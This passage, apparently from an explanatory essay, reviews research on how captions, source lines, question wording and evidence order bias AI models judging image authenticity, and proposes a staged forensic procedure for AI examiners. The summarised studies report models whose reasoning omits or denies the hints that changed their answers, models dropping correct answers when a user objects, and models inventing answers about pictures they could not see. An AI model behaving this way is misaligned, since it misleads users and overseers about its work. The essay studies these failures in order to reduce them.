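- **Image only:** the picture and the question, without text.
- **Joint:** picture, question and false text together, with an instruction to give priority to the picture.
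- **Step by step:** the same material, with an instruction to compare picture and text before answering.
- **Firm instruction:** the same material, with a stronger instruction to trust the picture.
- **Witness only:** the model describes the picture without receiving the text, and this description counts as the answer.
- **Leaky witness:** the model describes the picture with the text in view, then a second call to the model settles the answer.
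- **Staged:** the model describes the picture without the text, then a second call receives the description and the text and settles the answer.

The table shows accuracy on the odd pictures, in per cent.

| Condition | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 | Kimi-K2.5 | Qwen3-Instruct | Qwen3-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 26.3 | 8.6 | 56.3 | 36.1 | 56.2 | 35.7 |
| Joint | 7.9 | 52.3 | 66.7 | 49.3 | 77.8 | 41.7 |
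| Step by step | 48.1 | 65.1 | 46.2 | 39.5 | 55.5 | 55.1 |
| Firm instruction | 50.5 | 71.3 | 80.8 | 68.3 | 76.0 | 62.3 |
| Witness only | 49.7 | 39.7 | 54.9 | 32.5 | 48.3 | 35.9 |
| Leaky witness | 63.7 | 71.7 | 81.8 | 64.0 | 64.5 | 75.6 |
| Staged | 84.2 | 79.9 | 86.4 | 58.8 | 68.0 | 80.0 |

GPT-5.1 was right only 7.9% of the time when the false text appeared beside the picture, and its answers adopted the false claim in 92% of cases. When it had to write a description before receiving the text, it was right 84.2% of the time.

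Withholding the text accounts for only part of that rise. The leaky witness condition, which also has two steps but keeps the text visible throughout, already reached 63.7%. The difference between the last two rows is a fair measure of the effect of withholding. It is 20.5 points for GPT-5.1 and between 3.5 and 8.2 points for four other models, while Kimi-K2.5 did 5.2 points worse when the text was withheld. A description alone was also not enough. Every model did much better in the staged condition than in the witness-only one, perhaps partly because the second step turned a long description into an answer to the question.

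Some models benefited from the text even though it was false. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 8.6% with the image alone to 52.3% in the joint condition, and Qwen3-Instruct did best in the joint condition. Lai and Huang suggest that a sentence can point a model to the part of the scene that the question concerns. The joint prompt's instruction to favour the picture, which the image-only prompt lacked, may also have helped. True text raised Claude's accuracy by 20.7 points but lowered that of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-Thinking by 8 to 14 points. Nobody had separately checked that the supposedly true sentences were all true, so the drop is hard to interpret.

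The wording of the text also matters a great deal. GPT-5.1's accuracy in the joint condition was 7.9% with the original false sentences, written by Gemini 3 Flash, but 68.0% when GPT-4o wrote new false text for 100 of the odd pictures. With the new text, staging raised its accuracy only to 85.0%. The other three models in this follow-up did better in the joint condition than in the staged one. The 7.9% is therefore a result for one model with one style of false sentence and cannot be taken as the usual effect of a caption.

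### One line in a medical record

Chiu, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Text Over Image*, varied the accompanying text in an actual authenticity task. They collected 1,200 genuine chest X-rays and skin images and used Google's image editor, popularly called Nano Banana, to make a fake version of each with a different diagnosis. Seventeen models then labelled each image real or fake. Every image came with a short medical record, and the researchers added one line to it, either "Source: Hospital", "Source: AI-preprocessed" or "Source: Edited by Nano Banana".

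The last of these had a large effect. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, had recognised 97.6% of the genuine images from one X-ray collection. With the line added, it recognised none of them. Averaged over the 17 models, accuracy on genuine images fell by 56 to 66 percentage points, depending on the collection, while accuracy on the false images rose by 59 to 64.

These two changes nearly cancel out, so the models became hardly any better or worse at telling fake images from real ones. The line moved their decision criterion, making them call far more images fake whether or not they were. A test that used only fakes would have seemed to show a large improvement.

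The vaguer term "AI-preprocessed" had a weaker effect in the same direction. The word "hospital" made little difference on average, since most models already accepted most of the fakes as real. But when a model had caught a fake, the word made it change its verdict between 46% and 75% of the time.

It is debatable whether all this counts as error, since an investigator would want to know that a record describes an image as edited and could reasonably give that some weight. The line was uninformative in the experiment only because the researchers had attached it to genuine and false images alike, which the models could not have known. But an examiner should not let the line change their reading of the image itself. Chiu and colleagues therefore asked the models for a second verdict, in the same answer, based on the image alone. When the line had turned a correct verdict on a genuine image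 into a wrong one, general-purpose models more often changed only the overall verdict and kept the image-only one. The medical models tended to change both, which is closer to what Green did when he revised the features he had marked.

Telling a model to disregard the line mostly failed, as it had with Dror's five experts. When Chiu and colleagues told MedGemma-27B to ignore the source on the images where the line had misled it, the model got between 2% and 28% of them right. It got more than 90% right when it received the image without any record.

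The way a question is asked can also influence an authenticity verdict. *Towards Explainable Fake Image Detection with Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o, now an old model, with several differently worded prompts about each image. For 22% of the images, at least one verdict contradicted another. Some disagreement is understandable because the prompts directed attention to different aspects of the image, but a user who asks only once won't see it. Replacing "fake" with "generated" made GPT-4o refuse less often and hardly changed its accuracy.

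### Order and irrelevant details

Language models also respond to the order in which they receive evidence, although order, unlike a caption or a source line, carries no information about the evidence. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 summaries of six real Polish criminal cases and asked them to rate guilt from 1 to 10. Each summary had an incriminating part and an exonerating part. Both models gave higher ratings when the incriminating part came last, as Polish lawyers and laypeople had in an earlier experiment with the same cases. The effect was smaller in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o.

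Bessis and colleagues also tried three changes to the instructions. Asking GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced the effect of order by about a third of a point on the scale. Asking GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating increased the effect by about 0.4 points. None of the three changes eliminated the effect in either model.

In some trials of the same experiment, the model had to rate guilt after the first part as well as at the end. The extra rating raised GPT-4o's final ratings in both orders, and GPT-5.2's when the incriminating part came last, although the evidence was the same. This complicates procedures that record a judgement at every step. The cases were all text, so the effect may be different when a model examines a picture.

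A sentence about one person can change a model's judgment about another. In an experiment reported in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (Kumar, Flint and colleagues, 2026), models filled in "he" or "she" for a person of unstated gender, such as a mechanic. The researchers then put a sentence in front that used a pronoun for a different person, such as a customer. That pronoun became the best predictor of the models' choice, even though the added sentence revealed nothing about the mechanic.

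Irrelevant material can also make answers less stable without pushing them in a particular direction. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) reports this for 13 vision-language models labeling text accompanied by an irrelevant image. But *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that completely irrelevant additions barely changed how well most models judged whether requests and replies were safe. An addition unrelated to the question may be easier to disregard than one that suggests an answer, as seemed true for the human examiners.

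### Influence that the answer does not mention

Human examiners often don't notice that case information has affected them. An AI system's written reasoning can leave out what changed its answer, so a caption may have influenced the verdict even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether reasoning models acknowledge hints that change their answers. Twelve open models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark about which answer the user favoured. When a hint changed the answer, the share of cases in which the model's reasoning acknowledged its influence ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. For hints about the user's opinion, the share was 53.9%. An earlier study had found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These percentages depend on how acknowledgements are classified, and different methods gave results up to 13 points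 apart on the same answers.

A simple keyword search suggested a much larger gap between the models' reasoning and their final answers. The hint was mentioned in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers, which are all that many chatbot users read.

Asking a model whether accompanying information changed its verdict may not reveal the influence. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) added short cues to moral dilemmas and other forced choices, and the cues shifted models' choices by 12 to 18 percentage points on average. Some cues backfired, moving a model away from the option they favoured. When asked about these cases afterwards, the models correctly identified the cue but denied that it had affected them 78% of the time. That figure comes mostly from GPT-5.2. Cues rarely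 backfired on DeepSeek, and when they did, it usually said that the cue had pushed it the other way.

Backfiring also means that nobody can correct a verdict by assuming it shifted towards the user's view. A remark that a photograph looks fake might make one model more likely to call it fake and another more likely to call it real.

A model that correctly dismisses a forged document may still adopt what the document claims. The closest parallel to forensic work is *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), which tested four small open models on yes-or-no questions about medical scans. When a model answered correctly, a scripted user disagreed, in half of the conversations with a fabricated prescription that gave the opposite answer. In 915 conversations the model dismissed the prescription as evidence while still giving the correct answer, but in 40%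 of these it later switched to the wrong one. One model switched in 77% of such conversations and another in 11%. Under one script, the prescription made the second model more likely to keep its correct answer.

### Glasgow, Tel Aviv and the Full Fact trial

Outside the laboratory, nobody controls what accompanies a picture. Full Fact's 2026 trial, which recorded 39 major errors, comes closest to an experiment because reporters asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT the same neutrally worded question just before publishing a fact check and again afterwards, when the models could find the article.

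So a leading question from the user cannot explain the errors, though the captions on the original posts might. The second round shows that a search result can change a verdict. Every model that had wrongly accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane corrected itself after Full Fact's article appeared. But Gemini 3.1 Pro still called genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated, and Grok still accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant.

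OpenAI's objection that the trial used a programming interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT is fair, but its complaint about prompts with links matters more here, because a link may lead a model to the caption without the picture. Even so, a model that cannot open a picture should tell the user. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, replaced pictures with blanks and asked nine open models questions about the pictures. In 28% of cases, the blank registered inside the model and affected its output, yet the model made up an answer. When human readers checked, 80% of these answers contained no sign that the picture was blank. The newest models tested, the Qwen3-VL generation, hardly ever made up answers in this way.

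Google's objection that the Gemini models were out of date is weaker for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Full Fact described as part of Google's most recent generation. Google also said that when it retested the claims on the Gemini website, they "were consistently debunked". But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted the company. By then Gemini could probably find the published fact checks, which Full Fact had already shown can change a chatbot's answer. The result may well reflect what users would have seen that day, but it isn't good evidence of how Gemini handles a picture that nobody has checked yet.

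The trial included the Glasgow fire video, whose origin Full Fact established by matching it to a clip the BBC had also used. ChatGPT, like Grok, placed the video in Tel Aviv, but claimed that it matched footage an Israeli news outlet had posted in October 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same wrong month. The caption could explain the wrong city but not the wrong date. Perhaps ChatGPT and Gemini had found the same misleading source, although Full Fact does not identify one. Full Fact's account does not suggest that a caption caused Grok's mistake about the photograph.

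Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it for Iran War Content* (2026) describes an AI-generated video of a missile barrage. When a user asked about it in English, Grok called it real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel. When asked in Arabic, Grok linked it to Gaza. The language of the question may have caused the difference, but Grok also gave contradictory answers about other items, so its answer might have changed even if someone had asked twice in English.

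### Where the likeness to human bias fails

Wieners had a reputation and a laboratory's record to protect, and the FBI stood by its identification for more than a month after the Spanish police disagreed. An AI system has no career to protect, and it often errs in the opposite direction by giving up a correct answer too easily. The four models that Ahmed and colleagues tested abandoned 80% of their correct answers when a user kept disagreeing, usually at the first objection.

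A model can also stick to an earlier mistake. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) inserted false statements into models' reasoning and measured how often they recovered. On questions about everyday scenes, nine of ten models recovered significantly more often when the correct information was available as text than when they had to check the picture. The average difference was 35.5 percentage points. A model may therefore keep a wrong first description of a photograph even though the photograph is still available to check.

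A user can open a new session that contains neither the earlier description nor the caption, whereas a human examiner like Green could not forget Mayfield's print. This works only if the product does not carry over notes from previous conversations or look the picture up online. A new session also does not remove what the model learned in training, which may include a famous picture and the public verdict on it.

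Researchers can also easily ask a model the same question many times. Dror needed five experts, access to their old cases and up to a year to find out whether a story would change their minds. Bessis and colleagues ran 720 separate trials for each model under each set of instructions. Repetition alone does not remove bias, since a caption that biases every run in the same direction also biases the average. But someone could show Grok the Glasgow video fifty times with the caption and fifty times without it, keeping everything else the same, and measure how much the caption changed the answer.

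## Choosing what the AI examiner sees, and in what order

An examiner who never sees a caption can't be influenced by it, but examiners need some of the information that can mislead them, such as the suspect's fingerprint. Since 2008, forensic scientists have developed procedures that withhold some information entirely and delay the rest until the examiner has written down a first reading. They designed these procedures for people, but several of the steps are easier with an AI system because a user can open a new session that contains no information about the case.

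### From DNA mixtures to any kind of evidence

In *sequential unmasking*, the examiner records a reading of the item before receiving anything else, and then gets further information one step at a time. Krane, Ford, Gilder and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Unmasking*, proposed it for DNA, because an analyst who already knows a suspect's profile may read unclear signals in a way that fits it. Their protocol runs as follows:

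1. The analyst examines the crime-scene sample alone, lists the DNA variants in it, estimates how many people contributed and judges whether the test may have missed anything. The analyst then writes down which variants would include or exclude a person.
2. The analyst receives the profile of anyone whose DNA ought to be there, such as the victim of an assault, and works out what the unknown person contributed.
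3. The laboratory calculates what share of the population would fit.
4. Only now does the analyst receive the suspect's profile and compare it with the written record.

A case manager who knows all the details of the case decides what to test and gives the analyst the information needed to do it. This can include background such as the surface a sample came from, which may determine how to extract the DNA. Krane and colleagues also worried that case managers would accidentally reveal other details to analysts, and suggested an "information firewall" between them.

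Their procedure let analysts revise the first reading as often as they liked if they documented each change. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, thought this too lenient, since documenting a change does not stop bias from causing it. In their version, *Linear Sequential Unmasking*, examiners also record how confident they are in each judgement, and the laboratory limits later changes. It might cap their number, or allow additions but no deletions. Or it might let examiners revise tentative judgements freely, but require a blind second examination before they revise confident judgements.

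Green changed his reading of five features after seeing Mayfield's print. A ban on changes would have preserved four correct readings and one mistake. The 2008 procedure would have allowed all five changes, provided he wrote them down. We can't tell whether the confidence rule would have stopped him, because nobody recorded how sure he was at the start.

Roger Koppl, who had signed the 2008 letter, later argued that examiners asked to record their confidence might choose a label according to how likely later information was to overturn their judgement. Whether the 2015 version improved on the original would then depend on how a laboratory treated mistakes. Biedermann and Gittelson (2019), in their *Commentary on "Strategic choice in linear sequential unmasking"*, replied that laboratories should score confidence against the truth, and that a reversal does not prove the first judgement wrong.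 They suggested a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, with the truth counted as 1 or 0. Someone who is 80% sure and says so has an expected penalty of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If the same person claims to be certain, the expected penalty is 0.20, so reporting their actual confidence gives them a lower expected penalty. The rule needs cases with known answers, which a laboratory has in tests but rarely in casework.

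In 2021 Dror and Kukucka published *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded*, or LSU-E, which also covers work without a comparison sample, such as autopsies and digital forensics. It ranks information by three criteria, which Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, define:

- *Biasing power* is how strongly the information might push an examiner towards a particular conclusion.
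- *Objectivity* is how little its meaning varies with the beliefs of the person reading it.
- *Relevance* is how essential it is to the task.

Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned the criteria into a worksheet. The user names a piece of information and its source, rates it from 1 to 5 on each criterion, explains the ratings and notes what the laboratory will do about it. The worksheet reverses two of the scales, so a high number is always bad. These are some of the ratings they suggest:

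| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crime-scene sample itself | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| The suspect's sample | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Rankings from a fingerprint search | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Another examiner's decision | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| The suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Knowing that a case depends on the result | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The numbers are informed guesses. The last row rests on the Georgia DNA study, which did not assign the background story at random. Quigley-McBride and colleagues also leave each laboratory to decide what rating is high enough to withhold information from the examiner entirely. Still, the table separates the decision about whether the examiner sees something from the decision about when. The suspect's sample and the confession are both strongly biasing, but the examiner needs the sample to do the job, so it comes late, while the confession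 can be withheld permanently.

### Asking a neutral question

Suppose an insurer doubts a photograph of a dented car, and an employee writes to an AI examiner: "A customer sent this with a £4,000 claim. We think he added the dent with AI. Can you confirm?" The employee has supplied a motive for fraud and the insurer's opinion, mentioned only one explanation, and asked for agreement. In the experiment by Islam and colleagues, bare assertions like "we think he added the dent" made GPT-5.4-Mini abandon most of its correct answers.

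A neutral version might read: "List the features of this image that bear on how it was made. For each one, estimate how probable it would be if the image were an unaltered photograph, and how probable if someone had edited part of it with software. If the image is not good enough to judge, say so." It leaves out the sum and the customer because neither affects what an edited dent would look like.

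The neutral version also leaves out the dent. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, gives similar advice about witnesses who try to recognise somebody in a video. Investigators should ask whether the witness can identify "anyone", because a question about "person X" prompts the witness to look for X. However, an examiner who is asked only a general question may miss a small edit. The insurer can therefore save the answer to the general question and then ask about the dent, along with a headlight, the number plate and a shadow, so that the request doesn't reveal which part is in doubt. Fingerprint researchers use a similar method, called an evidence line-up, which puts the suspect's print among other people's. Quigley-McBride and colleagues lower their rating of a comparison's biasing power from 4 to 2 when the examiner uses a line-up.

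It also helps to use the same wording for every item. If the insurer sends the careful prompt only when it suspects fraud, anyone who regularly handles these requests will learn that the careful prompt means suspected fraud. An AI examiner with memory of earlier chats might learn this too.

### Sorting the case file

Cuellar, Mauro and Luby (2021), in *A probabilistic formalization of contextual bias in forensic analysis*, put the National Commission's test of task relevance into a formula. Adapted to authenticity, a piece of information is task-irrelevant if, under each proposition,

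P(findings | proposition, information) = P(findings | proposition)

The examiner needs a new fact only if it would change what we expect to find in the picture, either assuming the picture is generated or assuming it is a camera photograph. This holds even if the fact is strong evidence about which proposition is true.

Most case files contain things that are partly relevant, and the person sorting the file has to take them apart.

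The case manager can withhold a place name in the caption, such as "Tel Aviv", until someone asks where the picture was taken. But the caption might also mention that the photographer used a long exposure. The case manager can pass on that detail and withhold the rest, because the examiner should expect blur in a genuine long-exposure picture.

Metadata are part of the file, so its examiner eventually needs them. Exposure time and image dimensions affect what a genuine picture should look like. Other fields hold text that somebody typed, such as a title, a description or a note about editing. This text can be informative, but an examiner may rely on it instead of examining the image, as the medical experiment showed with the line "Source: Edited by Nano Banana". A sensible order is to show the examiner the pixels first and then the technical fields, and to send typed notes directly to whoever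 weighs all the evidence.

The AI examiner should record any oddities in a picture before it sees the claimed camera model, just as a fingerprint examiner should record the features of a crime-scene print before seeing the suspect's. The AI examiner needs the camera model to know what noise and compression a genuine picture should have, but if it sees this too early, it may excuse an oddity as a quirk of that phone. The claim may also be false, because a forger can choose a camera model that suits the forgery.

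**Chain of custody.** The examiner needs to know how the file was processed. If a messaging service compressed it twice, the examiner should expect traces of double compression even in a genuine photograph. The names and reputations of the people who held the file affect how likely tampering is, which is for the court to judge.

Whether anyone has alleged forgery is irrelevant to the examination, but the alleged method may be relevant. If one party says that a signature was copied from a 2019 contract, the case manager can obtain the contract and write up the claim as a proposition without naming the party. The examiner studies the disputed signature before looking at the contract.

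People find it hard to ignore another tool's score, even when it is meaningless. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared an unknown offender's face with three candidates. They judged a candidate more similar to the offender when told that facial recognition software had given that candidate a high score, although the researchers had assigned the scores at random. In that task, 74% of participants picked one of the candidates as the offender, but all three were innocent. Some participants would have picked somebody without the scores, so the 74% doesn't measure the scores' effect.

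For fingerprint searches, Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest that a second analyst run the search and shuffle the candidates. The main analyst judges them in random order, then sees the computer's rankings and has to justify any change of mind. An AI examiner could likewise see a detector's score only after making its own judgment, and have to justify any change. But a vision-language model can't perceive sensor noise or misaligned compression blocks without help, so withholding all tool output would deprive it of real evidence. It makes sense to treat a noise map as a measurement and show it to the examiner after a first look, but to treat "97% fake" as a second opinion and give it to whoever combines the results.

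Case managers can also withhold too much. Freeman and Strömmer (2021), in *Re: Letter to the Editor*, objected to LSU-E with the example of George Floyd, who died while a Minneapolis police officer knelt on his neck. To avoid bias, the pathologist chose not to watch the video before the autopsy. The autopsy found no clear injury to the airway, but it found fentanyl and heart disease, which could have suggested a different cause of death. Freeman and Strömmer argue that an investigation of a sudden death in custody should start with the circumstances. *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, by contrast, recommends that a pathologist examine the body first.

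The two sides are partly asking different questions. A pathologist can record injuries without knowing what happened, but can't always infer the cause of death from them. Dror and Kukucka had themselves acknowledged that masking some information can impede the investigation of a death in custody. In authenticity work, an examiner can look for traces of editing without knowing the story behind a picture, but needs to know what the event was to establish whether the picture shows it.

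Freeman and Strömmer also suggest checking a conclusion by changing the identities in the case, keeping the other facts, and asking whether the conclusion would change. In the Floyd case, they imagine a large man kneeling on a small handcuffed woman and ask whether anyone would list the fentanyl in her blood as a cause of death. This is a thought experiment for a human examiner, but one can run it on an AI examiner by submitting the same picture in new sessions and changing only the supposed sender.

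### Why even helpful context should stay out

Withholding information that points to the truth may seem perverse, but it prevents the double counting that left the jury too sure in the earlier example of the confession. Suppose the insurer's records show that the customer once submitted a generated picture. Suppose also that such a record is ten times as common among people who submit generated pictures as among people who submit genuine ones. The record then has a likelihood ratio of 10. The examiner, looking at the picture alone, finds features with a likelihood ratio of 5. By the rules of probability, the two together are worth

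LR(record and findings) = LR(record) × LR(findings, given the record) = 10 × 5 = 50

An examiner who knows about the record and takes it into account will report 50, the correct value of all the evidence. But if the dispute goes to court and the court also learns about the record, it will multiply by 10 again and reach 500.

If one in a hundred claims of this kind involves a generated picture, the correct odds that this one does are 50/100, a probability of 33%. The court's odds are 500/100, a probability of 83%. It will probably find against a customer who is more likely than not to be honest, even though all the information was accurate and the examiner multiplied correctly.

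The court could avoid this by dividing by 10 if it knew that the examiner had included the record. But an examiner who was influenced without noticing can't tell the court what to divide by. An examiner who never sees the record reports 5, and the court multiplies by 10 once. Withholding the record from the examiner loses no information, because the court still has it.

The formula also shows why the examiner needs task-relevant information. Suppose metadata are missing from 5% of genuine photographs that come straight from a camera and from 90% of generated pictures. The likelihood ratio for missing metadata is then 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. If the picture went through a service that strips metadata from everything, the metadata would be missing whether the picture was genuine or generated, so the ratio is 1. An examiner who didn't know about the service would report 18 instead. Nobody else is likely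 to correct the mistake, since the court relies on the examiner to say what missing metadata mean.

The error grows with the number of examiners. Suppose the record is worth 10 and two experts examine independent features of the picture, each worth 5. The correct total is 10 × 5 × 5 = 250. If both experts include the record in their own figures and the court counts it again, the total is 10 × 50 × 50 = 25,000. Cuellar and colleagues found in simulations that even minor biases early in a forensic analysis can lead to large errors in the final judgement of guilt. Dror calls this accumulation a bias snowball.

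Cuellar and colleagues divide the work between examiner and court somewhat differently. They think an analyst should use the likelihood ratio to calculate posterior odds, starting from the assumption that every possible suspect is equally likely, and may present those odds to the court. This risks another kind of double counting, because the court has its own starting odds. An analyst can avoid the problem by reporting only the likelihood ratio.

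When someone asks a chatbot about a picture out of curiosity, with no court involved, the best single answer uses all the evidence, provided the chatbot has all of it and the user simply adopts its answer. But a user who supplied the context and already believes it should get the 5 for the picture alone, then multiply it by the 10 for the context, so that the context is counted only once.

### What the evidence supports so far

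The first objection to sequential unmasking was that nobody knew whether it was necessary. Jeffrey Wells, a biologist, replied to Krane and colleagues in 2009 that the frequency of bias in DNA analysis was unknown, so that after the change "we wouldn't know whether or not any good had been done". Brent Ostrum, a document examiner with Canada's border agency, then checked the studies Krane's group had cited in support. Several had tested students, and one, with 180 mental health experts, had found no significant bias. Ostrum wanted more research before laboratories tried to fix a problem they might not have.

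In reply, Krane and colleagues defended a 1984 experiment by Larry Miller with 12 handwriting examiners. All had completed their training, and four were working for police agencies and had qualified as experts in court, though Ostrum had dismissed the group as college students. Each examined three forged cheques. Six received biasing information, along with handwriting from one suspect, who was innocent. Four of them wrongly concluded that he had signed the cheques, one was undecided, and one, a trainee, cleared him. The other six received no case information and handwriting from three suspects, and all six correctly cleared all three.

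If the five failures had been distributed among the examiners by chance, all of them would have fallen in the same group only about 1.5% of the time. But the successful examiners both lacked the story and had several suspects to compare, and either difference could have helped them. Miller also did not test the order of information, since the successful group never received the story.

Krane and colleagues argued that laboratories should not wait for more data, because sequential unmasking required almost no extra resources and other sciences already used blind procedures. The first reason is weaker, because a laboratory that separates case managers from analysts has to reorganise its staff, as their 2008 letter had acknowledged. Sequential unmasking does take little extra work with an AI examiner, often no more than a second session.

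More recent experiments have tested order directly, with discouraging results. In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) asked 308 people to assess a fictitious rapist's risk of reoffending. Most had no experience of such work. Participants filled in part of a standard risk scale based on age and criminal history, learned that the correct result was below-average risk, and then stated whether their own assessment would match the scale. Some also read irrelevant details, such as the man's lack of empathy for the victim, either before or after using the scale.

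| Irrelevant details | Participants who departed from the scale |
|---|---|
| Never given | 48% |
| Given after using the scale | 72% |
| Given at the start | 76% |

Almost everyone who departed from the scale raised the risk. Withholding the details made a large difference, but delaying them made hardly any. The data were about 7.5 times more probable if delay had no benefit than if it had one. That ratio fell to 2.75 when Oberlader and Verschuere excluded the 76 participants who had used the scale incorrectly, so the evidence against a small benefit is not very strong.

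*Blind to the Truth?* reports a similar result. In the study, 467 people scored a statement by an alleged victim of sexual abuse on four criteria, then judged its overall credibility. Background information did not change the four scores, whether it came early or late. It strongly biased the overall judgement, and delaying it did not reduce the bias.

Kukucka and Quigley-McBride objected that the first of these experiments did not test LSU-E, because it only delayed irrelevant information, which LSU-E requires laboratories to exclude altogether. They also objected that real experts don't receive feedback on the correct score. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, replied that the feedback gave all participants the same starting point, and that delaying irrelevant details is often the only option for forensic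 psychologists, who have to read the whole file. They accepted that they had tested only one part of the method and that future studies should use experts.

The critics are right about what LSU-E requires. However, CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), a summary from an American research centre for forensic statistics, describes LSU-E more loosely, as still effective at any point in an analyst's work, and the experiments do undermine that claim. If irrelevant information reaches the analyst before the final judgement, a careful first reading apparently does little to protect that judgement. But the first reading remains as a separate record, and in the credibility experiment, anyone who used the four scores instead of the overall verdict would have avoided the bias. An AI examiner's first report should therefore remain part of the result, even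 if a later stage produces another verdict.

### A staged examination by an AI system

Oberlader and Verschuere list deepfake image detection among the tasks to which researchers have applied LSU-E. The closest experiment for AI examiners is Lai and Huang's. Most models in it did better when a description came before the text, but one did worse, and some did better still with the text in view from the start. The experiment tested whether models could report what pictures showed, so it supports the following procedure only indirectly.

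1. A *context manager* takes charge of the case file. This person or program keeps the original item, writes the propositions, sorts the file and fixes the order of release in advance.
2. The context manager prepares a working copy of the item with a neutral filename.
3. A new session, with memory and web search switched off, receives the working copy and the standard question. It returns its observations, an estimate of their strength and its confidence.
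4. The context manager saves this report with the time and a hash, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. It is now locked.
5. The context manager releases the task-relevant information one piece at a time. The examiner records a reading and its confidence before each release.
6. A separate session receives the locked report and the later readings, and reconciles them. It has to name the piece of information behind every change.
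7. The final report includes the locked reading, the reconciled one and the log of changes. Task-irrelevant information goes to the person who will decide the case, and to neither session.

For the dented car, the log might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Information released | LR for "edited" | Confidence | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working copy only | 5 | Medium | |
| Sent through a messaging service | 2 | Medium | Compression may explain the blocks around the dent |
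| Claimed phone model | 2 | Medium | No change |

A reader can see from the log that the messaging service accounts for the whole drop from 5 to 2, and an expert can check whether that is reasonable. If the ratio had jumped to 50 after the AI examiner was told the phone model, someone should have asked why. The numbers are the AI's estimates, and they should be called likelihood ratios only if tests on pictures whose authenticity is known support them.

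It is harder to decide whether the reconciling session should receive the picture again, and the 2008 and 2015 procedures disagree over the same issue. A session that has the picture can correct an oversight, but it can also reinterpret a shadow to fit the new information, as Green did with his ridges. Withholding the picture prevents that reinterpretation but leaves the first session's mistakes uncorrected. A compromise in the spirit of the 2015 rules is to let the reconciling session request another look. The context manager then puts a neutral question about that part of the picture to a new session that has seen none of the file.

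Recording a judgement at every step can affect later judgements. In the Polish criminal cases, asking GPT-4o for an interim rating of guilt raised its final ratings. Users can check for this by running some sessions in which the examiner receives all the task-relevant information at once and answers only at the end. If those answers differ a good deal from the step-by-step ones, the procedure is contributing to the result. Users can also run the first stage several times to see how much the examiner's reading varies before any further information is released.

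A program is a good context manager for mechanical jobs, such as renaming files and removing typed fields, because it does them the same way every time. A person or a language model is needed to judge whether a sentence in an email is task-relevant, and has to read the email to do so. Krane and colleagues' worry that case managers may accidentally reveal information also applies here. A language model that summarises a file for the examiner may convey the suspicion through its choice of words, even if it leaves out the accusation. The context manager can reduce this risk by passing on fixed fields, such as "file type: JPEG" and "sent through: messaging service", instead of free text.

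### How information leaks in

Biasing information can reach the model even when the prompt is neutral. A filename such as "fake_dent_2.jpg" reveals the suspicion if the product sends filenames to the model. So does a web address that includes the headline of a fact check. Some products also add a user's saved instructions, such as "I investigate insurance fraud", to every conversation. The context manager can avoid most of this by naming files with numbers and using an account that has no saved instructions.

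Text inside the picture is harder to deal with. The context manager can crop a screenshot to remove the caption and comments, but then the examiner sees only part of the item, and the report should mention that. Sometimes the text is the item itself, as in a disputed letter that contains a confession. Dror, Thompson and colleagues give the similar example of handwriting and voice samples, where the meaning of the words can bias the examiner. An examiner can study isolated letters and the edges of the ink before reading the sentences. Covering all text would be a mistake, though, because garbled lettering on a shop sign may be the best evidence that a picture is AI-generated.

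For recordings, Dror recommends that jurors hear the audio before they read a transcript, because reading it first would lead them to listen for its words. An AI examiner that receives a video with subtitles faces the same problem. The subtitles can often be removed as a separate track, unless they are burned into the image.

Reverse image search can return both the most useful and the most biasing information. It may find an earlier copy of the photograph without the dent, which would be very strong evidence of editing. It may also find a page headed "FAKE", or a hundred posts repeating the same false caption. The context manager can run the search separately and, once the first report is locked, pass on the matching images without the pages around them. Even then, the examiner should describe the disputed picture before seeing its supposed original. A search engine, like the fingerprint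 computer in the Mayfield case, is good at finding things that look alike, and the earliest copy it finds is not necessarily the original.

A product that remembers past conversations may carry an earlier suspicion into an examination that is meant to be blind. Temporary chats or a programming interface usually avoid this, though a user should check what the product does. Earlier items in a long session can also affect how later ones are judged. Quigley-McBride and colleagues give the results of earlier, similar cases a biasing power of 4, because examiners come to expect more of the same. Someone who submits twenty generated pictures in one chat and then a genuine photograph may run a similar risk, and can avoid it by opening a new session for each picture.

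## Measuring how often the AI examiner is wrong

Showing an AI examiner only the picture, without its caption, removes one cause of error, but the examiner can still be wrong. A court or picture desk therefore also needs to know how much weight to give its conclusions. This requires what forensic scientists call validation, which means testing the examiner on many items of known origin and counting its mistakes.

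### What a validation test must contain

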